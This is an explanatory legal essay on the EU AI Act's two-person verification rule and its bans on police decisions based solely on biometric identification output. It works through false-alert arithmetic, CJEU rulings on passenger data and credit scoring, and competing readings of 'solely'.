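# Human checks on biometric identification: the two-person rule and the ban on acting on a match alone

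## What does a biometric identification system produce, and which rules govern acting on it?

Biometric identification is the automated comparison of one person's biometric data with many stored records to find out who that person is. Biometric data describe a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, fingerprints, voice, way of walking or typing rhythm. Police use identification systems to identify people in camera footage, and broadcasters use them to find public figures in their archives.

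A wrong identification can lead to the arrest of someone who was never at the scene. The European Union therefore included two human checks in its AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The solely-on-output ban forbids certain decisions with an adverse legal effect on a person if they are based only on the system's output. The two-person rule requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops or markets a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

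### From a picture to a list of names

Suppose a street camera records a stabbing and clearly captures the attacker's face. Investigators take a still from the footage, called the probe image. Software finds the face in it and converts the face into a template. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a template as a mathematical representation of a person's salient features. In practice it is a string of numbers, produced in current face recognition by a trained neural network.

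The system stores a template of the same kind for every record in a reference database, such as a file of people police have arrested before. It compares the probe template with each stored template and produces a similarity score, a number for how alike the two are. The scale varies between products, so a score of 0.8 may mean different things in different systems.

A biometric identification system's output depends on how it is configured. One option is to report a match only when a score exceeds a set threshold. Live camera systems usually work this way, and their output is an alert. Raising the threshold makes the system flag fewer strangers but miss more of the people on the watchlist, especially in dim or angled pictures. The other option, common in investigations, is to return a ranked list of the ten or fifty records with the highest scores for a detective to look through.

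A candidate list can be full even when the attacker is not in the database, because the software ranks records by score and returns the highest. It can return an empty list only if a threshold also trims the results. A larger database makes it more likely that some stranger closely resembles the attacker. If each person has only one record, a list of ten contains at least nine people who are not the person in the picture.

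The Commission's draft includes a search of this kind, in which police run a face against their databases after a terrorist attack, get ranked candidates and then need other evidence to corroborate any of them. Elsewhere the draft gives "score 8/10 that this is Person A" as a possible result. This wording is unfortunate because a similarity score measures the resemblance between two templates. The probability that Person A is in the picture also depends on how many other people the system compared and whether the database included the person in the picture.

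Police can also search in the opposite direction, comparing every face in hours of footage with a single template of the person they want to find. The European Commission accepts that this one template can count as the reference database.

### How many alerts are right

In a hypothetical example, a camera films 100,000 passers-by, 5 of whom are on a watchlist. The system detects 90% of those 5, which gives 4.5 true alerts on average. It wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other 99,995 people, which gives about 10 false alerts. Only about 31% of the roughly 14.5 alerts are therefore correct.

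An officer who acted on this system's alerts would stop the wrong person roughly two times in three, even though the provider could truthfully advertise that the system raises no alert for 99.99% of people who are not on the list.

In general, if *N* people pass, *w* of them are on the watchlist, the system detects a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alerts that are right is

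*dw* / (*dw* + *f*(*N* − *w*)).

With 50 listed people in the crowd instead of 5, the same software would give 45 true alerts and still about 10 false ones, so 82% would be right. Cutting the false flags to 1 in 100,000 while keeping 5 listed people would also make about 82% of alerts right. If nobody on the list walks past, every alert is false, however good the software. A deployer therefore cannot judge how far to trust an alert from a laboratory error rate alone, and also needs a rough estimate of how many listed people are likely to come by.

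An alert is still a very good reason to look more closely at someone, though a bad basis for arresting them. It raises the chance that a random passer-by is on the list from 5 in 100,000 to about 31%, some six thousand times higher.

### Which searches count as remote identification

The AI Act distinguishes biometric identification from biometric verification. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reprints the Act with the latest changes marked in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 3 defines identification as the automated recognition of human features to establish who someone is, by comparing that person's biometric data with those of individuals in a database. Verification is an automated "one-to-one" check of someone's identity against data they provided earlier. An airport e-gate performs verification when it compares a traveller's face with the photograph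 on the passport's chip. If it also sends the traveller's face to a criminal database, the European Commission counts that as identification.

The rules below apply only to *remote* biometric identification, which Article 3 defines as identifying people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance". The test is active involvement, so distance matters less than the name suggests. To be actively involved, people have to consciously present themselves to the sensor; a sign announcing the cameras is not enough. A search with a fingerprint from a crime scene is therefore remote, while a face scanner at a power plant's entrance is not, even though it compares each arrival with a whole database of authorised staff.

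The legislators went easier on verification and access control because they judged that these probably have a minor impact on fundamental rights, whereas remote systems can process the data of many people who do nothing to take part. They give this reason in the European Commission's *Recital 17*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles.

That reasoning fits the e-gate well but fits some of the European Commission's other examples badly. The Commission's *Biometrics* page counts searching a database with footage from a stadium's wall cameras after an incident as remote identification, but not checking each arriving visitor against a list of banned fans, because visitors step in front of the camera to get in. Yet the gate check is a watchlist search, and its expected number of false alerts is calculated in the same way as for any other.

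Police may photograph a suspect after an arrest and run the picture against a database. The Commission's draft guidelines do not treat this search as remote, because the suspect is actively involved. On that reading, neither the AI Act's two-person rule nor its ban on acting solely on the system's output covers what police do with the result. The final guidelines could change this.

Remote identification is real-time if capture, comparison and identification all happen "without a significant delay", and post-remote otherwise. Limited short delays still count as real-time, so that deployers can't avoid the stricter rules for live systems by inserting a pause. The legislators set no number of minutes, but *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* suggests that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. Screening everybody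 who enters a concert is real-time use, while filming everybody who enters and searching the footage after an incident is post-remote use, even if the cameras and software are the same. If an officer covertly photographs someone with a phone and submits the picture for an immediate search, that may count as real-time use, depending on the circumstances.

### The three rules

The difference in timing matters a great deal to police. Article 5 of the Act prohibits them from using real-time systems in publicly accessible spaces unless this is strictly necessary for one of a few aims:

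- finding missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying suspects in certain serious crimes.

Even then, the Member State must have passed a law that permits the use, and a court or independent authority must normally authorise it in advance. The Commission gives the example of using live face recognition to search for a shoplifter, which is illegal. The rules are less strict for recorded material. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the conditions, which include an authorisation for some targeted searches. Police may request this authorisation up to 48 hours late, and they don't need it for a first attempt to identify a suspect, such as the stabbing search above.

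The two safeguards come from three provisions.

| Provision | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(3): solely-on-output ban | Law enforcement use of a real-time remote system in a publicly accessible space | Law enforcement authorities and bodies acting on their behalf | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 26(10): solely-on-output ban | Law enforcement use of a post-remote system | Law enforcement authorities | 2 December 2027 |
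| Article 14(5): two-person rule | Any action or decision based on an identification from a remote system, real-time or post-remote | Providers, who must design or specify the check, and through it public and private deployers; the law may exempt some authorities | 2 December 2027 |

Both bans depend on the word "solely", which the Act does not define. *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory text, repeats the ban. For recorded footage, the ban applies more widely than the authorisation requirement. The European Commission reads it as covering every law enforcement use of a post-remote system, including the first attempt to name a suspect, and as adding to the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

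The two-person rule is in the last paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14*. It applies to one entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which the Act permits under strict requirements. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the entry, which covers remote biometric identification systems but excludes biometric verification. The entry is not limited to police or public places, so it includes a company that searches footage from its own private premises for a burglar's face.

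### Dates, and systems already in use

As of December 2026, only the ban in Article 5(3) applies. It has the narrowest scope of the three provisions, since it matters only in countries that have legalised live police use. The other two were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by sixteen months. Legislators cited late technical standards and national supervisory authorities that did not yet exist. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Until the postponed provisions apply, a police force that runs recorded footage against its files is bound by neither of the AI Act's two safeguards, though data protection law still applies.

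Article 111 gives older systems longer to comply, in some cases indefinitely (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 111*). If a high-risk system comes onto the market or into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards share, have until 31 December 2030 if they enter service before 2 August 2027. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act also gives the 2030 date. Article 111 gives older systems no extra time to comply with the prohibitions in Article 5, so the ban on police use of live systems applies to them too.

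The grace period applies to a type and model of system. Under the amending regulation, once a provider has lawfully placed one unit on the EU market before the deadline, it may keep selling identical units afterwards on the old terms. Private deployers of these systems have no final date for compliance, so a shopping centre could install face recognition in 2029 without needing a second person to verify matches, provided that the same model was on sale by late 2027 and its design has not changed.

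### Police and private deployers

The two safeguards apply differently to police and to a supermarket that compares its customers' faces with a private list of suspected thieves. The ban on acting on a match alone covers police in both live and recorded searches, but Article 14(5) allows Union or national law to exempt them from the two-person rule on the ground that it is disproportionate. The AI Act does not apply the ban to the supermarket, but the supermarket must follow the two-person rule, with no exemption beyond the grace period. Its use of such cameras may still be unlawful under other legislation, because classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful.

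The division is only rough, partly because data protection law separately limits automated decisions, including those made by companies. Private bodies can also fall on the police side. The European Commission explains in its guidelines on prohibited practices that a transport company providing security at the request of the police, under their instructions and supervision, is doing law enforcement in the sense of the Act, while a bank looking for fraudsters on its own behalf is not.

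Migration and asylum authorities are the least regulated. Article 14(5) also lets the law exempt them from the two-person rule, and the bans in Articles 5(3) and 26(10) apply only to law enforcement. An asylum office that used remote identification for a purpose unrelated to crime could therefore be subject to neither safeguard under the AI Act.

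## Why may an adverse legal decision not rest on a match alone?

The EU's legislators stated the ban on acting on a match alone without explaining it, and Recital 35, as the European Commission publishes it, gives no reason either. Older laws and a court judgment on airline passengers suggest four possible reasons: a match is weak evidence, people cannot contest a bare score, someone must take responsibility for the decision, and being judged by a machine alone offends human dignity. It matters which of these is right because face recognition keeps improving. If weak evidence were the only reason, the ban would lose much of its justification once systems made almost no mistakes.

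### Resemblance, identity and guilt

To arrest someone because of a match, police must infer that two similar images show the same person and that this person committed a crime or is wanted for one. The software helps only with the first inference. In the stabbing example, the footage shows the attack, so correctly identifying the attacker nearly settles who committed it. But if a camera outside a burgled shop recorded everybody who walked past that evening, even a correct identification would show only that the person was in the street. A watchlist alert also depends on the list being correct. For example, the software may correctly identify a woman who is still on the list even though a court withdrew her arrest warrant last week.

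The inference from resemblance to identity gets weaker as the database grows. Suppose that software wrongly matches two strangers in a share *f* of comparisons, and that police search *N* records, none of which belongs to the person in the picture. The chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

If *f* is one in a million, that chance is about 1% for a file of 10,000 people and about 63% for a file of a million. A search of ten million records would produce ten false matches on average. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is not quite true because databases contain brothers and twins. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, so it isn't necessarily worse to search. But a score that would be convincing in a search of a small local file may be weak evidence in a national one.

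A near-perfect system would almost remove the problem of lookalikes. If it made one error in a trillion comparisons, about one in 100,000 searches of ten million records would go wrong. A match would still not show that the person was guilty, but some decisions depend only on identity. If a fugitive is the subject of a valid arrest warrant, police need only establish who he is, and a match from such a system would do that. It's hard to see why the evidence argument should then require police to have anything more.

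Even for today's systems, the argument directly supports only a requirement that police have enough evidence, whatever its source, rather than a ban on acting on a match alone. The AI Act has no parallel ban on relying on a single eyewitness, who may well be less reliable than the software. The ban is easier to defend as a rule of thumb. An officer in a hurry is unlikely to work out how the size of the database or the number of passers-by affects the value of an alert, and a flat rule makes that calculation less important. On this view, police should look for corroboration such as location records, because checking the same two photographs again can expose a poor match but can't show what the person did.

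### When at least five in six hits are wrong

The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2022), considered real error figures in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case that a Belgian human rights organisation brought against Belgium's law on passenger data. The law implemented *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the PNR Directive after the passenger name records that airlines create for bookings. Airlines send these records to a national passenger information unit, which automatically compares them with databases of wanted people and objects, and with pre-determined criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. As in live face recognition, a computer screens a great many people to find a few, although the comparison does not use faces.

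Staff who individually reviewed the people flagged by the automated processing in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six were false hits, according to a Commission working document that the CJEU relied on. The court called this number of false positives "fairly substantial" but did not strike the system down, because the processing had also helped to identify passengers who did present a risk. It held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people.

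The figure is limited because it combines hits from databases with hits from the criteria and treats the reviewers' own conclusions as correct, so it doesn't measure how many errors they missed. It also can't be applied to face recognition, which uses different data and produces different errors.

*Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires the unit to have every hit "individually reviewed by non-automated means" before it passes the result on to the police or another competent authority. According to the judges, the unit must not pass on a hit if it raises no reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or if there is reason to believe that the processing led to a discriminatory result. They also require governments to give the reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and the units to document the reviews so that others can check whether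 they were lawful.

Under a separate provision, Article 7(6), the authorities may not base a decision solely on automated processing if the decision would have an "adverse legal effect" on someone or significantly affect them in another way. The CJEU took this to mean that the authorities must consider the result of the human review and, where applicable, prefer it to the computer's result. The court had already required individual re-examination in an earlier judgment on the automated analysis of phone traffic and location data, likewise because of the unavoidable margin of error.

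European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties organisations, objects in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) that the judges let manual review excuse an error rate above 80% and ignored confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see. The criticism has force because the judges' reasoning works only if reviewers catch most of the false hits, and the five-in-six figure does not measure how many they catch.

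### Answering a score

If a reviewer misses an error, the person affected has to get it corrected. France addressed this early in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of what became the French data protection law of 6 January 1978, which gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

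In *Ligue des droits humains* the judges similarly required that passengers be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. Once a case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The person concerned must be able to examine them too, except where state security is under threat. In its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, recommends clear rules on when authorities may withhold information.

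The judges ruled out machine-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention or review, because the directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria. They added that such opaque technology might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a hit, which could make human review pointless and deprive people of their right to an effective remedy. This followed the opinion of the Advocate General, who advises the court. EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights* reports his view that human review is effective only if people can understand why the algorithm flagged someone.

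A face recognition network normally stays fixed after training, so the objection to criteria that change on their own does not obviously apply to it. The objection to opacity does apply, because nobody can explain why two templates received a score of 0.83.

How much this harms someone depends on what they are trying to disprove. A woman whom police wrongly match to a picture doesn't have to refute the network's reasoning if she can show that she was at work at the time. Someone flagged as a future offender has no such alibi to offer. But if the woman was at home alone, she needs to know how good the probe image was, how many records police searched, what threshold they used and who else was on the candidate list, none of which the score shows. The need to contest a match is therefore a stronger argument for disclosing these details than for banning reliance on a match alone. A human verifier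 who can say only that the faces look alike gives her no more to answer than the software did.

With a near-perfect system, far fewer people would need to contest a match. Those few might be worse off than people who contest one today, because they would have to convince police and judges who had never seen the system fail.

### Someone to answer for the decision

A detective who orders an arrest can be asked to justify it. If detectives could act on the system's output alone, they would naturally answer that the computer identified the suspect, and the provider could reply that it only supplied a ranking. The ban is meant to prevent this by making somebody form their own view. The CJEU's reading of Article 7(6) gives that view legal weight, since the authorities may have to prefer it to the automated result. The duty to keep records helps a court find out later how the review went.

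An authority can, however, take responsibility for its decisions without having a person look at every case. Many countries issue speeding fines largely automatically from camera evidence, and the authority still answers for a wrong fine. Similarly, a police force could accept liability for every mistaken arrest and name a senior officer responsible for choosing and running the system. Individual checks can even put the blame on the wrong person, because an officer who has twenty seconds and two blurred pictures may have to answer for a fault in the provider's software.

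This argument would still apply to a near-perfect system, because someone must answer for even a rare mistake. It's strongest where the decision involves discretion. Being certain of a man's identity doesn't settle whether to arrest him now, in front of his children, or to send him a summons. Where a decision involves no discretion, the argument supports clear liability more than it supports a human check.

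### Judged by a machine

The argument from dignity doesn't depend on error rates. Article 1 of the French law of 1978 requires that computing serve every citizen and not harm "human identity", human rights, privacy or freedoms. Article 2 bars administrative and private bodies from using an automated profile of someone's personality as the sole basis for a decision that involves assessing human behaviour, and it bars courts from basing such a decision on a profile at all.

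The legislators did not let judges weigh a profile even alongside other evidence. This suggests that they were not worried only about mistakes, but thought judging a person's conduct was a task for people. The idea lasted, and when France adapted its law to new EU rules forty years later, *Amendement n° COM-60* (Joissains, 2018) proposed that no court decision may rest on profiling. A Senate committee adopted it. In the National Assembly, *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) kept the same distinction between courts and others in the rules on police data.

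Dignity is a good reason to object to software that judges people's character or predicts their behaviour, but a much weaker reason to object to a face match. A match identifies someone, as a fingerprint does, and few people would find that degrading in itself. The judgment begins when someone decides what to do with the person. Dignity would therefore require a human to decide whether to arrest or charge, however accurate the system, but it gives no reason to doubt the match or look for more evidence. Software may also compare faces better than people do, so critics can ask whether it is more dignified to be wrongly arrested through human error than to be left alone because a machine was accurate.

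### From personality profiles to face matches

The early French rule would probably not have covered a face match, because a match does not define anyone's profile or personality. The first EU rule, Article 15 of the 1995 data protection directive (95/46/EC), had a similar limit. It gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The directive also excluded public security and criminal law, so it did not apply to police matches.

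On 27 April 2016 the EU adopted three laws that extended the rule: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) and the PNR Directive. The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive refer to automated processing "including profiling", so the rule no longer applies only to processing that evaluates someone's personality. The GDPR covers companies and most public bodies, and the CJEU applied its Article 22 to credit scores in *SCHUFA* (2023). The Law Enforcement Directive covers police and other authorities when they deal with crime.

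| Provision | Whose decisions | What may not be the sole basis | Exceptions in the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978, Article 2 | Administrative and private bodies (stricter for courts) | An automated profile of someone's personality | None |
| Directive 95/46/EC, Article 15 | Public and private bodies, outside security and criminal law | Automated evaluation of personal aspects | Contracts; laws with safeguards |
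| GDPR, Article 22 | Companies and most public bodies | Any automated processing of personal data | Contracts; laws with safeguards; explicit consent |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Police and other authorities dealing with crime | Any automated processing of personal data | Laws with safeguards, including a right to human intervention |
| PNR Directive, Article 7(6) | Authorities that may receive passenger data | Automated processing of passenger data | None |
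| AI Act, Articles 5(3) and 26(10) | Law enforcement | The output of a remote biometric identification system | None |

The AI Act's wording is closest to the PNR Directive's. Both refer to an "adverse legal effect" and, unlike the Law Enforcement Directive, neither lets national law make exceptions. But the AI Act omits the words "or significantly affects", which appear in both directives. If a police measure seriously disrupts someone's life without changing their legal position, only the older data protection rules may apply, and those can be weaker in national law. For example, Forteza's amendment limits the French ban to processing meant to predict or evaluate personal aspects, which a face match alone arguably does not do.

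The AI Act's wording is so similar to that of Article 7(6) of the PNR Directive that a court might interpret it as the CJEU interpreted that article, and require police to prefer a human reviewer's conclusion to the system's. The comparison is imperfect because the PNR Directive separately guarantees that a person reviews every hit, whereas national law may exempt police from the AI Act's two-person rule.

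### How the ban entered the AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, Article 5(3) dealt only with permission to use live systems. Police would have needed prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority (Ni Loideain, 2021). The proposal already included a check by two people, but it did not prohibit decisions based solely on a live match.

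The Council and Parliament, which had to agree on the law, then took opposing positions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022 and wanted to keep live use available to police. Parliament voted on 14 June 2023 for a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. Such a ban would have left police with no lawful live matches to act on. For recorded footage, Parliament demanded judicial authorisation, while the Council wanted only to classify the systems as high-risk and have their users notify the authorities.

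*The Member States' Wish List*, by the journalist Henning, published a text that the Council presented during the final negotiations of 6 to 8 December 2023. The text banned adverse decisions based solely on the output, but only those made "by the judicial authority", which would also authorise live use. Read literally, it would have stopped a judge from issuing an arrest warrant on a match alone but allowed an officer to make an arrest on the same match.

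The final Article 5(3) names no particular decision-maker, so it covers the officer too. The legislators also added a ban for recorded footage, Article 26(10), which the Council's text had not proposed. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it applies to decisions "by the law enforcement authorities". The ban is part of a wider compromise on recorded footage. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note on the final deal, lists an authorisation requirement and a prohibition on untargeted searches among the other new safeguards.

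Legislators were more specific in the Act's ban on predicting crime. It prohibits assessing the risk that someone will commit an offence solely from a profile or personality traits, but exempts systems that support a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 5*). The ban on adverse decisions based solely on a system's output contains no such phrase. Police must have something besides the match, but legislators did not specify whether that has to be independent evidence or whether an officer's own comparison of the two pictures is enough.

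## What counts as a decision based "solely" on the output?

Suppose an officer gets an alert, compares the two pictures, agrees that they show the same man and arrests him. On a weak reading of the ban on decisions based solely on the output, the arrest is lawful because the officer's own comparison adds enough to the match. A strong reading also requires corroboration, such as location records or a witness, so the arrest would be unlawful. The wording of the AI Act slightly favours the strong reading, but the earlier data protection rules on which the ban is based favour the weak one. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) lean towards requiring further checks, but they do not bind courts, and only the CJEU can settle the question.

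### Decision, adverse legal effect and output

The AI Act does not define "decision". Under recital 71 of the GDPR, a decision "may include a measure", so a physical step such as detaining someone can be one. A turnstile that locks automatically after a match should count too, because otherwise police could avoid the ban by removing the officer. The two-person rule is worded more broadly and applies to any "action or decision". Following a man through a station because of an alert is an action, but it probably isn't a decision with a legal effect.

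A legal effect is one that changes someone's rights or duties. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* lists EU data protection regulators' examples for similar wording in the GDPR, including effects on contractual rights and on the freedom to vote, associate with others or take legal action. Loss of liberty clearly belongs with these. Harm alone is not enough. If detectives question a man's employer because of a match, he may lose his job without any change to his rights. The effect must also be adverse, so police may release a suspect because the software identifies somebody else, but they may not arrest that person on the match alone.

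Article 3 of the Act, as Osborne Clarke reprints it, gives "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as examples of an AI system's outputs. These clearly include alerts, scores and candidate lists. It is less clear whether they include the record behind a match, such as a note with the alert that the man is wanted for murder. Either way, the ban makes sense only if police need a further reason to believe that they have the right person. An arrest warrant entitles them to arrest the wanted man but is no evidence that this passer-by is him. If an officer could count the warrant as a second basis for the arrest, police would never be acting solely on the output, because they have some reason for putting every person on a watchlist.

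Police might also run the picture through a second company's software. The rule on recorded footage covers the output of "systems", in the plural, so a decision based on two programs that agree would still be based solely on output. The rule on live use uses the singular, but a court would be very unlikely to let police satisfy it by buying another program.

### Live and recorded searches

Article 26(10) covers only decisions made by law enforcement authorities, while Article 5(3) applies no matter who makes the decision. The European Commission counts prosecutors as law enforcement authorities when they carry out law enforcement tasks, as well as bodies that national law entrusts with public powers against crime, but its examples do not include judges.

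The difference matters when police pass a match on to another body. Suppose a licensing office revokes a taxi driver's licence solely because police software matched his face to recorded footage of an assault. The office is not a law enforcement authority, so its decision falls outside Article 26(10). If the match had come from a live camera, the wording of Article 5(3) would cover the same decision. There is no obvious reason to protect the driver less in the recorded case, where there is more time to check the match.

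The rule on recorded footage is more demanding in another respect. The legislators wrote that "it shall be ensured" that police take no such decision. They didn't say who must ensure this, but Article 26 deals with deployers, so a police force presumably has to set up procedures that prevent these decisions. According to the European Commission's published text, the force must also document each use of the system in the police file and show this to the supervisory authorities on request. If the file contains only a match, the force will struggle to argue that its decision had any other basis.

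### What the Commission's guidelines add

The Commission covers the ban in one short passage of its 2025 guidelines. It says the ban applies even if a court or independent authority has authorised the use of the live system. Its example of a breach is police arresting and imprisoning someone for a serious crime because a face recognition system identified them, "without any further checks". Police could check whether the person was somewhere else, or whether anything else rules them out as the person they are looking for.

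Both examples concern facts outside the images, which fits the strong reading. But the Commission says only that checks "could" relate to them, so a careful look at the images might also count as a check. Its wording also allows a position between the two readings, in which police must look for reasons to doubt the match but may act if they find none. For example, police who look for an alibi and find none would have carried out a further check and could act on the match, even though they found nothing to corroborate it. This position mainly protects people who have an alibi.

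Elsewhere in the guidelines, the European Commission interprets "solely" in the ban on crime prediction. Anything police rely on besides a personality profile has to be "real, substantial and meaningful", because otherwise they could get round the ban by adding something trivial. The same worry applies to face matches. If a detective could satisfy the ban on acting on a match alone by noting that the suspect lives in the same city of two million people, the ban would be worthless. But the Commission drew partly on the crime prediction ban's exception for assessments based on objective facts, and the ban on acting on a match alone has no such exception.

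The guidelines cover only the prohibitions in Article 5, so they don't interpret Article 26(10), although the key words in the two articles are almost the same. The guidelines are still influential. For example, Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, uses them as the basis for *Prohibited practices*, its overview of the rules.

### The case for the weak reading

If an officer studies the pictures and concludes for herself that they show the same man, her decision rests on her own judgment as well as the system's output. The legislators could have explicitly required more, as they did earlier in Article 26(10), where police may skip the authorisation for a first attempt to identify a suspect if it is based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". The ban, two subparagraphs later, requires no such facts. The two-person rule also forbids police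 from acting on an identification unless two people have confirmed it, so one would expect police to be free to act once two people have done so.

Requiring corroboration can also be impractical, because police often have nothing but the match early in an investigation. After the stabbing from the earlier example, detectives may need to search the suspect's flat to find the knife, and the search is a decision with an adverse legal effect. If they need other evidence before they can search for it, some investigations will stop. With live cameras, a man can leave a station within a minute, long before anyone obtains his phone records.

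### The case for the strong reading

The best textual argument relies on a difference in wording between the GDPR and the AI Act. The GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which naturally contrasts with work done by a person. The AI Act bans decisions based solely on "the output". Output is information, so the natural contrast is with other information. A detective who reads an alert and orders an arrest has made a human decision, but has based it only on output. An officer who compares the pictures does more, but if the system put the candidate's photograph on her screen, she is largely studying its output more carefully. The argument isn't conclusive, because she is also looking at the crime scene picture, which the police supplied to the system.

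The weak reading would also make the ban nearly redundant wherever the two-person rule applies, since two people will already have compared the images. The Commission's view that the ban comes "on top of" Article 14 also suggests that the ban adds something. Supporters of the weak reading can reply that the ban matters where national law exempts police from the two-person rule. For live systems, the ban will also have been in force for almost three years before the two-person rule applies.

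In the crowd of 100,000 described earlier, the system raised about 4.5 true and 10 false alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer confirms 95% of the true alerts and wrongly confirms 20% of the false ones. That leaves about 4.3 true and 2 false alerts, so nearly one in three confirmed alerts is still wrong. Now suppose that police also require location evidence, and that they find it for 80% of the right people and 2% of the wrong ones. About 99% of the remaining alerts are then right, but police have to let one in five correctly identified people go, at least for the time being.

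Corroboration helps so much because a stranger who looks like the suspect is no more likely than anyone else to have been near the crime. A second look at the faces lacks this advantage because the software selects strangers who resemble the suspect, so its mistakes tend to be cases that people also find hard.

Police who use live systems lawfully usually have some other information already, because Article 5(2) allows them to use these systems only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". In one of the Commission's examples, police have a photograph of a wanted drug trafficker and reasons to believe that he will attend a festival. A tip like this makes an alert more likely to be correct, but it would equally support arresting anyone at the festival who looks like him, so it should not count as corroboration on its own.

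A court could avoid choosing between the readings by requiring more support for decisions with more serious consequences. An officer's comparison might then justify a two-minute identity check but not a night in a cell. This would be sensible, and proportionality is a familiar principle of EU law, but the text of the ban doesn't distinguish between decisions by how serious their consequences are.

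### What data protection law suggests

Data protection law offers the nearest guide, because regulators and courts have had to decide when a person's involvement makes a decision no longer "solely" automated. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) set out the regulators' test. A decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if employees merely rubber-stamp a computer's profiles, IAPP reports. The review has to be more than a "token gesture", according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds.

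This supports a demanding version of the weak reading. A reviewer can comply without finding any new evidence, provided she could have rejected the match. But she hasn't assessed *all* the relevant data if she only compares two photographs when the suspect is showing her a train ticket indicating that he was in another city.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, help to explain why a signature proves so little. They distinguish a person's causal role from how that person reaches a judgment. Someone whose approval is required before anything can happen is a necessary gate, "however routine" the approval. A person in that position may still form a view either independently of the machine or through its output. On the weakest possible reading of the ban, the required approval would be enough. The regulators' test requires more, and how much the officer's agreement counts as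 evidence depends mostly on how independently she reached it.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as *SCHUFA*, concerned an arrangement in which people formally made the final decision. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, make the decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

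The CJEU had to decide whether SCHUFA's score was itself a decision under Article 22. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers a refusal of credit (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court held that the score is a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases", and they thought that treating the score as only a "preparatory act" would risk circumvention of Article 22 (Law360, *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*).

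If this reasoning were applied to police, it would matter how often verifiers disagree with the system. Frequent agreement is not suspicious in itself, because the system's alerts may usually be right. But if only 31% of alerts are right, as in the hypothetical crowd, and officers confirm 95% of all alerts, at least two-thirds of their confirmations must be wrong, and a court could reasonably conclude that their review adds nothing.

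The analogy has limits. The AI Act already distinguishes the output from the decision, so a court has less reason to treat the match as itself a decision. Article 22 has exceptions that soften the effect of a broad interpretation, but the AI Act's ban has none, so judges may hesitate to interpret it broadly. Finally, it is more reasonable to expect corroboration from police than from a bank, because a match is a claim about a present fact, which police can often test with a fingerprint. A credit score predicts behaviour, and a loan applicant cannot easily prove that she would have repaid.

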